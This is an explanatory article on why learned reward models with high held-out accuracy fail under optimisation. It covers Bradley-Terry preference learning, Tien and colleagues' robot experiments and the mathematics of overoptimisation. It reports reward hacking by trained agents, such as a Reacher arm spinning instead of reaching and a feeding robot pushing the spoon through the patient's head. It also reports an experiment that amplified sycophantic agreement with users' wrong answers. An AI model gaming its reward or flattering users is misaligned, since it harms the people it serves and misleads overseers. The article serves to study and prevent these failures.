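# Why learned reward models can look accurate and still fail badly when optimised

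## How a reward is learned from comparisons and then optimised

A reward model is a function that scores the behaviour of a robot or other artificial agent. Engineers fit it to human judgements instead of writing it by hand, then train the agent to earn a high score. Even when a reward model agrees with the judges on almost every test example, an agent trained to maximise its score can behave terribly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem, which they called reward misidentification, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They list earlier, mostly anecdotal reports from Atari games, simple robot navigation and the fine-tuning of language models.

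### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that picks the actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a trajectory.

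In Reacher, a standard test problem, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. The state includes the joint angles, their angular velocities and the offset between fingertip and target. The action is the torque at each joint. The reward at each step is the negative of the fingertip's distance to the target plus the squared size of the torques, with both terms counted as penalties. An arm that reaches the target quickly using small torques therefore ends with a total reward a little below zero.

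That formula fits on one line because the simulator contains the exact position of the target. Most household tasks have no such value to read. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula over camera pixels would define "clean". A robot trained on a rough approximation often satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 114 methods, that even where a formula is feasible, engineers have to write a new one for each task, so the work grows as a general-purpose robot takes on more tasks.

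A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this is hardly possible for a body that has many joints and is quite unlike a human one. Recognising good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it, and Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons between behaviours much more easily than consistent scores.

Other researchers had learned from rankings before, mostly on smaller problems, but the modern method began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues made the idea work with deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 answers per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, the function that measures how good a behaviour really is. The researchers also trained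 a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 answers that took less than an hour to give.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A pile of comparisons is not yet a reward. Reinforcement learning needs a number, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, name this as the price of comparisons: they are easier to collect than accurate scores, but someone has to convert them. The usual conversion is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward of trajectory A and r(B) for that of trajectory B. The model then gives the probability that a labeller prefers B to A as

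P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(B)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))), so only the difference between the totals matters. Similarly, in chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win, and the absolute level of the ratings has no meaning by itself.

Suppose a reward model gives A a total reward of 1 and B a total reward of 3. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers B is exp(3) / (exp(1) + exp(3)), which is about 20.09 / (2.72 + 20.09), or 0.88. If the totals were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

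Fitting the model means choosing the parameters θ of a neural network so that the labels become as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, known as the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(preferred trajectory over the other),

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the labeller did choose B, the pair above adds −log 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. If the labeller chose A, it adds −log 0.12, about 2.13. A confident mistake is thus some seventeen times as expensive as an equally confident success, and training shifts the scores until such mistakes become rare among the labelled pairs. Behaviour that appears in none of the pairs does not enter the sum.

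Each label applies to a whole trajectory, but the network scores single steps. The label doesn't indicate which step, or which aspect of a step, made the trajectory better.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Tien and colleagues ran one of the simplest forms of the procedure on simulated robots. They collected trajectories from an expert policy, trained on the true reward, and replaced its action with a random one with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the runs ranged from expert to random. Their largest dataset held 324 trajectories, and they labelled all 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, to predict the labels, and stopped once the loss on a separate validation set had not fallen for ten passes through the data.

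The researchers next measured held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher total reward to the trajectory that the label favours. They used 60 other trajectories, which form 1,770 pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a prediction made with 51% probability counts as much as one made with 99%. The 1,770 pairs also carry less information than 1,770 independent pairs would, because they all come from the same 60 trajectories.

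The researchers then froze the reward network and trained a new policy for a million time steps, using only the learned reward. They evaluated the finished policy with the true reward. For comparison, they trained a second policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. If the second policy succeeds where the first fails, the difficulty of the task alone can't explain the failure.

Christiano and colleagues kept updating the reward model while the policy trained. The policy produces clips, people compare them, the reward model updates, and the policy trains on the new scores, all at the same time. This loop has advantages, but it makes the reward model hard to judge. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy trained alongside a reward model can perform well even when the same reward model, once frozen, fails to train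 a new policy from scratch. The paper argues that such a method has at most learned a policy, and that the reward model only served as an aid in training it. Training a new policy on the frozen reward model is therefore a stricter test of the reward model, and it matches what an engineer does when reusing a finished reward model with a stronger algorithm or a different agent.

Language models are trained in much the same stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the prompt is the state and the response is the action. People compare responses, and a reward model is trained on the comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The language model is then trained to increase the reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

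### Simulated labellers

In their experiments, Tien and colleagues used a program as the labeller. It had access to the true reward and by default preferred the trajectory with the higher total. This is common practice, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for it in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. A program answers immediately, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. They also know the true reward, so they can measure exactly how far the trained policy falls short of it. They couldn't do this with a human labeller, because they can't observe a person's reward function directly.

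A flawless labeller has another use here. If a reward model fails although every label was correct, bad labels cannot be the cause.

Lee and colleagues built some human faults into the program. Their labeller can choose at random, with odds that depend on how close the two clips' total rewards are. It can also weight the end of a clip more than the beginning, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, declare ties, or flip one answer in ten. Algorithms that did well with perfect answers often did poorly once the labeller could be wrong.

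All these variants treat human judgements as distorted versions of the summed true reward, but people may be judging something else. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash penalty, but they expect most people to prefer the second. When they collected human choices in a simple delivery game, a model based on how far the actions fell short of the best available ones predicted the choices better than summed reward did.

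People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) shifted people's choices by training them beforehand and by changing what the screen displayed. In some settings, rewording the question was enough. Human errors may also be more common on some comparisons than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models labellers whose mistakes depend on what the clips contain, such as labellers who err more when two clips look alike. A program that flips one answer in ten, by contrast, is equally likely to err on every comparison.

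It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On their simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. On one task human answers did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven simulated datasets. Most of the gap came from two walking tasks, and on one of them the score fell from 108 to 91. Simulated labels seem to be a reasonable but slightly optimistic substitute for human ones on tasks like these. But a program with a single true reward cannot represent tasks on which people disagree about what is good.

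### What comparisons leave open

If we add 100 to both totals in the earlier example, trajectory A has 101 and B has 103. The difference is still 2, so the predicted probability is still 0.88. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's score changes no label, so no number of comparisons can reveal the constant. The constant is harmless, because every policy gains the same amount and the best one remains the best.

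A constant added to every step is riskier. It cancels in the same way when clips are equally long, as Knox and colleagues explain, but complete runs may differ in length. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the exit. The best policy is to leave quickly. Adding 2 to each step makes the reward +1, so the best policy is never to leave, even though the comparisons between equally long clips stay the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers so often force all runs to the same length.

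*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains undetermined about a reward even with infinitely many comparisons. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover all possible complete trajectories, two kinds of change to the reward cannot be detected. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards, and Φ is any function of the state that takes the same value at every starting state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, leaving a constant that is the same for every trajectory. The other is any change to the reward for steps that no trajectory can reach. Neither kind of change alters which policy is best in that environment.

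Perfectly consistent labels reveal less than noisy ones because they give only the order of the trajectories, not the size of the gaps between them. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of yielding −10 or a prize. A consistent labeller ranks the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10.

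With unlimited data, most of the ambiguity that comparisons leave about the reward is harmless for training a policy in the same environment. Real datasets contain only some of the possible trajectories, so two reward functions can agree on every trajectory in the data and still train opposite policies. Large differences can also be harmless, since two reward functions may differ by hundreds on every trajectory and train identical policies. A measure of how close a learned reward is to the true reward therefore should not count harmless differences, and it needs to specify the behaviours on which the two are compared. Researchers have proposed several such measures.

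### The training distribution and the induced distribution

The trajectories used in the comparisons come from a source such as an expert policy with random errors mixed in. The range of behaviour this source produces is the training distribution. Held-out trajectories normally come from the same source, so held-out accuracy is an average over the training distribution too. High held-out accuracy rules out overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones of the same kind.

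The behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward has its own distribution, called the induced distribution, which may differ from that of the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that neither a clumsy expert nor a random policy would show. In Reacher, for example, the policy trained by Tien and colleagues spun the arm at speeds absent from the reward model's training data. Coverage is how well the labelled behaviours include those that an optimised policy may produce, and held-out accuracy does not measure it.

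Christiano and colleagues had already encountered this in 2017. In one experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The policy's behaviour changed as it learned, but the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Maximising that part led to what they called "bizarre behavior". In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies.

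How accurate a reward model needs to be also depends on how its scores are used. Liang and colleagues note that picking the best of several recorded runs only requires the reward model to rank those runs correctly. Training a policy on the same scores requires more, because training searches through everything the agent can do.

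## Three robot tasks in which an accurate reward model produced bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Researchers still build on it, although its simulated robots and tiny reward models are dated by the standards of late 2026. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues start from its findings and ask labellers to give a short reason with each comparison.

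Tien and colleagues deliberately made the learning problem easy. They used error-free labels and runs of every quality, and they extended the simulators' standard inputs to give the reward model all the information it needed to work out the true reward. A failure under these conditions could not easily be blamed on poor data or missing information.

### The tasks

One of the three tasks is Reacher, the two-jointed arm from the previous section. The other two come from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), an open-source simulator of robots that help people with disabilities. Each run in this simulator lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

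In the feeding task, a robot arm must bring a spoonful of small spheres, which stand for food, to a simulated patient's mouth. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth and as food goes in. It falls when the robot spills food, moves more than it needs to or pushes against the patient. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), which describes a virtual-reality version of the simulator, defines a successful run as one in which at least 75% of the food ends up in the mouth.

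In the itch-scratching task, the robot arm holds a small tool and scratches a randomly chosen spot on the patient's right arm. A scratch counts only if the tool moves along the skin between one contact and the next and presses with less than 10 newtons. A run succeeds if it contains at least 25 such scratches. Scratching is the harder of the two assistive tasks. When Erickson and colleagues released the simulator, their best robot, tested with a patient who kept still, succeeded in 54% of scratching trials and 88% of feeding trials.

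For each task, Tien and colleagues followed the procedure described earlier. They trained the policy three times, each with a different random seed (a starting number that determines the chance events in a training run), and averaged the results.

### What the robots did

The table shows their results with the largest dataset, which has 52,326 comparisons. The return is the total true reward of a run, so higher is better. The success rate is the share of a policy's runs that complete the task.

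| Task | Test accuracy | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | −42.7 | −5.6 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | −27.4 | 128.9 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | −47.2 | 248.4 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In Reacher, the reward model got only about 60 of the 1,770 test pairs wrong. The policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast, ignoring the target. The reward model correctly scored test runs in which the arm folded without spinning below runs in which the fingertip reached the target. Spinning raised the score because the model gave a small bonus for angular velocity.

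In the feeding task, the reward model correctly scored spilling food below feeding the patient. The trained robot moved the spoon to the patient's mouth, then through the head and out behind it. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have depended on the distance between them, so the score kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth.

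The scratching robot held its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in a circle. The reward model had correctly scored flailing below scratching in the test data, but the policy trained on it learned a different way to flail. In this task, the reward model gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints.

In the feeding task, the robot succeeded in 60% of its runs but had a negative average return. Success depends only on how much food goes into the mouth, while the return also includes the spoon's distance from the mouth and the force on the patient at every step. A robot can therefore deliver the food and then lose reward for the rest of the 20 seconds by continuing to push the spoon forward. The 40% of runs that failed also lower the average. For a real patient, the return would be more relevant, because the success rate doesn't reflect how the robot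 moves the spoon after delivering the food.

### A three-part test

A trained robot can behave badly for reasons that have nothing to do with a wrong reward. Tien and colleagues therefore required three things before they counted a case as reward misidentification. Write R(π) for the average true return of a policy π, and R̂(π) for its average total under the learned reward. Let π_L be the policy trained on the learned reward and π_T the policy trained on the true one. The conditions are:

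1. The reward model has low error on held-out comparisons.
2. R(π_L) is far below R(π_T).
3. R̂(π_L) is higher than R̂(π_T).

Low held-out error rules out overfitting, and also a network too small to fit the task.

Comparing true returns is necessary because many differences between two reward functions are harmless. The comparison also rules out the possibility that the task was too hard. In itch scratching, the policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 97% of its runs.

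Under the learned reward, the bad policy scored higher than the good one in all three tasks: 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, 277.2 against 124.0 in feeding and 16.6 against 10.3 in itch scratching. These scores rule out the explanation that the learned reward was fine and the training algorithm failed to maximise it. Reinforcement learning is unreliable, and a run that works with one reward function can get stuck with another. But if training had simply got stuck here, the good policy would have scored higher than the bad one. A training algorithm that was better at maximising the learned reward would still not have chosen the good policy over the bad one.

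The learned scores have an arbitrary scale, so we can't conclude anything from the gap being larger in feeding than in itch scratching. We also can't compare a learned score with a true return. We can only use the scores to tell which of two policies ranks higher under the same reward model.

The third condition shows that the good policy is not the best one under the learned reward, but it doesn't show that the best one is bad. Some other policy could score higher than spinning and also reach the target. Nothing in the results suggests that such a policy exists, but a million steps of training can't rule it out.

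A wrong reward is easy to confuse with a badly trained agent. In the teaching exercise *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent can end its run by falling into a pit. When the reward for the pit was +20, falling into the nearest pit was the best policy, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. When the reward was +5, avoiding the pits was the best policy, because falling in is better only when the reward is above about 7.8. The agent still went for the pit because it had not trained well enough to find anything better. The behaviour looked the same in both cases, and *Q-Learning Lab* at first mistook the +5 case for a fault in the reward. Calculating the best policy exactly made it possible to tell the cases apart. Nobody can do that calculation for a robot arm, but comparing learned scores is a practical substitute.

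### HalfCheetah, which fails the test

Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a small spacecraft. With the largest dataset, the reward model had a test accuracy of 0.943, but the policy trained on it had an average true return of −747, against 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, −1.4 against −6.3.

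In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons ordered 99.7% of the validation pairs correctly, better than in any of the tasks above. The policy trained on it still performed poorly, with a true return of 1,237 against 3,447 and a success rate of 33% against 86%. On these figures alone, HalfCheetah would seem the most striking case.

But under the learned reward, the poor policy scored 190.6 and the good policy 816.0. The training algorithm had failed to find a policy that scored more than four times as high. The low true return is therefore evidence of a failure in reinforcement learning, and the researchers expected longer and more careful training on the same reward model to produce a good runner. They attributed the reward model's relative success to the simplicity of the task. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward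 speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

With only 780 comparisons, the HalfCheetah reward model did score the poor policy trained on it above the good one, so the same task can pass or fail the test depending on the data. With the largest dataset, the reward model ordered these two policies correctly, but that doesn't prove it was safe to optimise. A stronger algorithm might still have found a third policy with a score above 816 and a poor true return.

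### How far the results reach

Three training runs per condition is few, and the published table gives averages without their spread. The spread matters because a run's reward model can learn either the right goal or the wrong one, with little in between. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, 2024) ran five seeds on each of six small grid worlds and found that a method's average performance depended mainly on how many of the five reward models learned the wrong goal. On a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the standard method had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8.

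We can still put limits on how much the runs varied in the robot tasks, because a success rate can't be below 0 or above 1. In itch scratching, an average of 0.013 over three runs means that no run on the learned reward succeeded more than about 4% of the time. In Reacher, no run on the learned reward can have exceeded 30%, and no run on the true reward can have fallen below 48%. So in both tasks, every policy trained on the learned reward did worse than every policy trained on the true one. If the choice of reward made no difference, all three learned-reward runs would score below all three true-reward runs one time in twenty, so each task is moderate evidence and the two together are fairly strong. The feeding result is less certain, because its average of 0.603 could come from three mediocre runs, or from two runs at 90% and one that almost never succeeded.

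The reward models were also very simple. They received 13 numbers per step in Reacher, 40 in feeding and 42 in itch scratching, and the largest had about 14,000 adjustable parameters. A reward model that works from camera images has far more inputs, and so more chances to pick up an accidental correlation, but a large pretrained one may also have learned that a spoon belongs in a mouth. The 2022 experiment can't show which effect is stronger. *CriticHack* (2026) tested this directly, with eight training runs per reward, and found that a large visual reward model also made one kind of failure more common.

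Because the labels were simulated, the experiment gives no failure rate for human comparisons. The 52,326 comparisons all follow from a single ranking of 324 runs, so they provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

### The contrast with goal misgeneralisation

A trained agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the designers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

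*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes cases in which a model behaves as if it had an unintended goal "despite receiving correct feedback during training". In one example, an agent had learned to follow an expert that visited coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot while its reward became more and more negative.

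The two failures differ in how the training reward scores the bad behaviour. The CoinRun reward gives nothing to an agent that misses the coin, so the designers could detect the failure by checking the score in the new levels. The learned reward in Reacher gives the spinning arm a higher score than an arm that reaches its target, so checking the score would suggest that the policy worked. The researchers also changed the CoinRun environment after training, whereas the Reacher policy failed in the environment it had trained in.

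The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases in which the goal given to a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Reward misidentification fits this category when viewed from the policy's side, because the policy competently maximises the reward it receives. The reward model, however, was given correct labels and generalised wrongly from them, which is much closer to misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralisation as occurring when two parameter settings for a network fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, and this applies to a reward network as much as to a policy.

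The remedy depends on which of the two networks has gone wrong. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Training the Reacher arm on more varied targets would not stop it from spinning, because the policy would still earn the bonus for speed. Correcting the reward model requires changing its inputs or the behaviours that the labeller compares.

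## How optimisation turns a small average error into a large loss

A reward model's held-out accuracy is an average over the training distribution, while the return of a policy trained on that model is an average over the distribution the policy induces. In Reacher, the return was terrible even though the reward model's accuracy was high. A short calculation shows how much the average error can grow from the first distribution to the second.

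### Average error under a new policy

Let x stand for one complete output, such as a robot's trajectory or a language model's answer. Write r(x) for its true reward, r̂(x) for its learned reward and e(x) = r̂(x) − r(x) for the error. The labelled outputs come from a distribution p, and the new policy produces outputs with probabilities q. The average size of the error under the new policy is

Σ q(x) |e(x)| = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · |e(x)|.

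Multiplying and dividing by p(x) leaves the value unchanged, but it turns an average over the new policy into a weighted average over the training distribution. The weight q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio, which is how many times more often x occurs under the new policy than in the training distribution. Replacing every weight with the largest one gives

average error under q ≤ largest density ratio × average error under p.

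Statisticians call the move from the training distribution to the new policy's distribution a change of measure. Suppose a behaviour makes up 1% of the training distribution and 60% of what the new policy does. The density ratio is 60, so an average error of 0.015 can grow to as much as 0.9. It reaches this bound if all the error lies in the outputs with the largest ratio. If the ratio is large only where the reward model is accurate, the actual error is far below the bound. If the policy does something that has probability zero in the training distribution, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

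The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, so an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimisation makes it more frequent in either case. Of two equally good outputs, optimisation favours the more overrated one. Errors that cancel out in the reward model's training distribution therefore stop cancelling, because overestimates become more common and underestimates become rarer.

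### The exponential tilt

To calculate how far the probabilities move, we need a model of training. The usual one is KL-limited training, in which the policy earns the learned reward and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty uses the KL divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Here p is the starting policy, and we can assume for now that the labelled outputs came from it as well. Training looks for the q that maximises

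average learned reward under q − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p).

β sets the strength of the optimisation. When β is small, the penalty dominates and the policy hardly changes. Training with no penalty is the limit as β becomes very large.

The exact optimum is the exponential tilt:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β r̂(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof. For any candidate policy q′, the quantity to be maximised equals (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q′ ‖ q). The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q′ is the tilt itself.

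The tilt multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(β × the difference in their learned rewards). If one output scores 0.5 more than another, its odds improve 2.7-fold at β = 2 and 148-fold at β = 10. Gans (2026) points out in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that economists use this formula in the logit model of choice, where a similar parameter determines how concentrated the choices are.

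Real training only approximates the tilt. In robotics, a policy controls its actions but not how the environment responds to them, so the formula is exact for whole trajectories only if the environment is deterministic.

The tilt also gives a simple rule for when more optimisation helps. If β increases slightly, the average true reward changes at the rate

Cov(r, r̂),

the covariance of the true and learned rewards over the outputs that the policy currently produces. If the higher-scoring outputs among these are also the better ones on average, the true reward rises. Otherwise it falls. High held-out accuracy usually means that the covariance is positive at the start of training, but the policy's outputs change as β grows, and so can the sign of the covariance.

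In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs. The formula for the tilt gives the last column of the table.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Learned reward | Probability at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | below 0.001 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | below 0.001 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.195 |
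| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.471 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.333 |

The learned reward correctly orders about 94% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting policy. The average true reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.67 as probability moves from a and b to c, and then falls to 0.40 at β = 20 as probability moves on to d and e. The learned reward ranks c, d and e in exactly the reverse of their true order. These three outputs make up only a fifth of the starting policy's behaviour, so their order has little effect on the 94% figure. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that performance in language models depends more on how accurate the learned reward is at the high end than on its overall error.

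Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its labels. One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Under this method, the true reward followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve d(a − b·log d) fitted better.

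The pattern still occurs with newer models and other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the score used for training had risen to 72%.

### Rare outputs that the reward model overrates

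In Wahi's example, optimisation helps before it harms. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simpler model in which it only harms. There is one good output and some bad ones. The bad outputs are rare under the starting policy, but the learned reward overrates them. For the calculations below, only the combined probability of the bad outputs matters.

Suppose the starting policy produces a bad output with probability 0.01. The bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of 0.5, and the good output has a reward of 0 on both. The error is then 1.5 on the bad outputs and 0 on the good one. On outputs from the starting policy, the average error is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 and the mean squared error is 0.01 × 1.5² = 0.0225.

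About 2% of random pairs contain one good output and one bad one, and the learned reward orders these pairs wrongly. All other pairs tie in true reward. If the good output were replaced by many that differed slightly in quality, and the reward model ordered those correctly, its held-out accuracy would be about 98%.

Under the tilt, the bad outputs have weight 0.01 × exp(0.5β) and the good one has weight 0.99. At β = 10, the weights are 1.48 and 0.99, so the bad outputs have 1.48 / 2.47 = 60% of the probability.

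| β | Share of bad outputs | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.005 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.013 | −0.027 |
| 5 | 11.0% | 0.055 | −0.110 |
| 10 | 60.0% | 0.300 | −0.600 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 0.498 | −0.996 |

An engineer who watches only the learned reward sees it rise at every step. Optimisation changes only the policy, so the reward model's accuracy on outputs from the starting policy is the same at β = 20 as it was before optimisation.

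Making the error rarer helps little. The bad outputs reach half of the probability when β = (1/0.5) × log(0.99/0.01), which is about 9.2. If they were a hundred times rarer, with a starting probability of 0.0001, the mean squared error would be a hundred times smaller and only 0.02% of random pairs would be misordered. The bad outputs would still reach half of the probability at β = 18.4, only twice the earlier value. The required β grows with the logarithm of the rarity because the tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by a factor that is exponential in β.

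Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this amplification on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. It could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The researchers scored the answers with a second model instructed to reward agreement. Tilting the first model's answer probabilities at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The result shows how much a moderate β can amplify a fault in a real model's probabilities, but it doesn't show how common such faults are, because the researchers made the second model faulty on purpose.

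### The coverage theorem

The loss in these examples depends on where the error lies as well as on its average size. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that includes both. They measure the quality of a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. The best policy by this measure is the tilt that uses the true reward. Regret is the gap in quality between that policy and the one trained on the learned reward. Their Theorem 1 is

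regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var(r̂ − r).

Var(r̂ − r) is the variance of the error over the labelled outputs, which may come from any distribution that includes everything the starting policy can produce. The mixed reward (1 − t) r̂ + t r changes gradually from the learned reward to the true one as t runs from 0 to 1, and each value of t has its own tilt. The coverage factor C is the largest density ratio, for any output, between any of these tilts and the labelled distribution.

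The proof is a change of measure applied to the variance. The regret equals the KL divergence between the two trained policies, divided by β. This can be written exactly as

β · ∫ (1 − t) Var_t(r̂ − r) dt, with t from 0 to 1,

where Var_t is the variance of the error under the tilt for the mixed reward at t. None of these variances can exceed C times the variance over the labelled outputs. Since the integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/2, the bound follows.

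The bound contains the variance of the error, not the mean squared error, so it correctly gives zero regret when the error is the same everywhere and therefore harmless.

Suppose the labelled outputs in the example with a bad-output probability of 0.01 and β = 10 come from the starting policy. The variance of the error is 0.0223 and the coverage factor is 60, so the bound on regret is 5 × 60 × 0.0223, or about 6.7. The actual regret is about 0.81, of which 0.60 is lost true reward and 0.21 is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

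So the bound of 6.7 is about eight times too large. It even exceeds 1.5, the gap between the largest and smallest errors, which the regret can never exceed. The bound is loose partly because the proof applies the largest density ratio to the whole path from the learned to the true reward, although the bad outputs become rare again within the first third of it. The bound is too loose to predict a loss. The theorem is more useful for showing that a small error on the labelled outputs guarantees a small regret only if those outputs also cover what the optimised policies produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this result to decide which outputs an expert should label.

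### Selection, extrapolation and search

People often describe every failure of this kind as the policy "exploiting" the reward model, which conflates selection, extrapolation and search. Selection favours overrated cases of a kind already in the data. Extrapolation gives wrong scores to cases unlike any in the data. Search is the process by which training finds high-scoring cases of either kind.

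Selection can mislead even when the measurements are unbiased, none of them is unusual, and nothing lies outside the data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, where the measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of e. An engineer who accepts the change whenever the measurement shows an improvement will accept it about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average, so the change appears to improve the system by about 0.53e.

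Whether selection can also make the true reward fall depends on how the error is related to quality. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises by Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each extra point of learned reward. With equal variances, it rises by half a point. Selecting for a higher learned reward therefore never lowers the expected true reward in this model. Since the true reward in their experiments did fall, they concluded that the fall had another cause, most likely that the reward model had become unreliable outside its training distribution.

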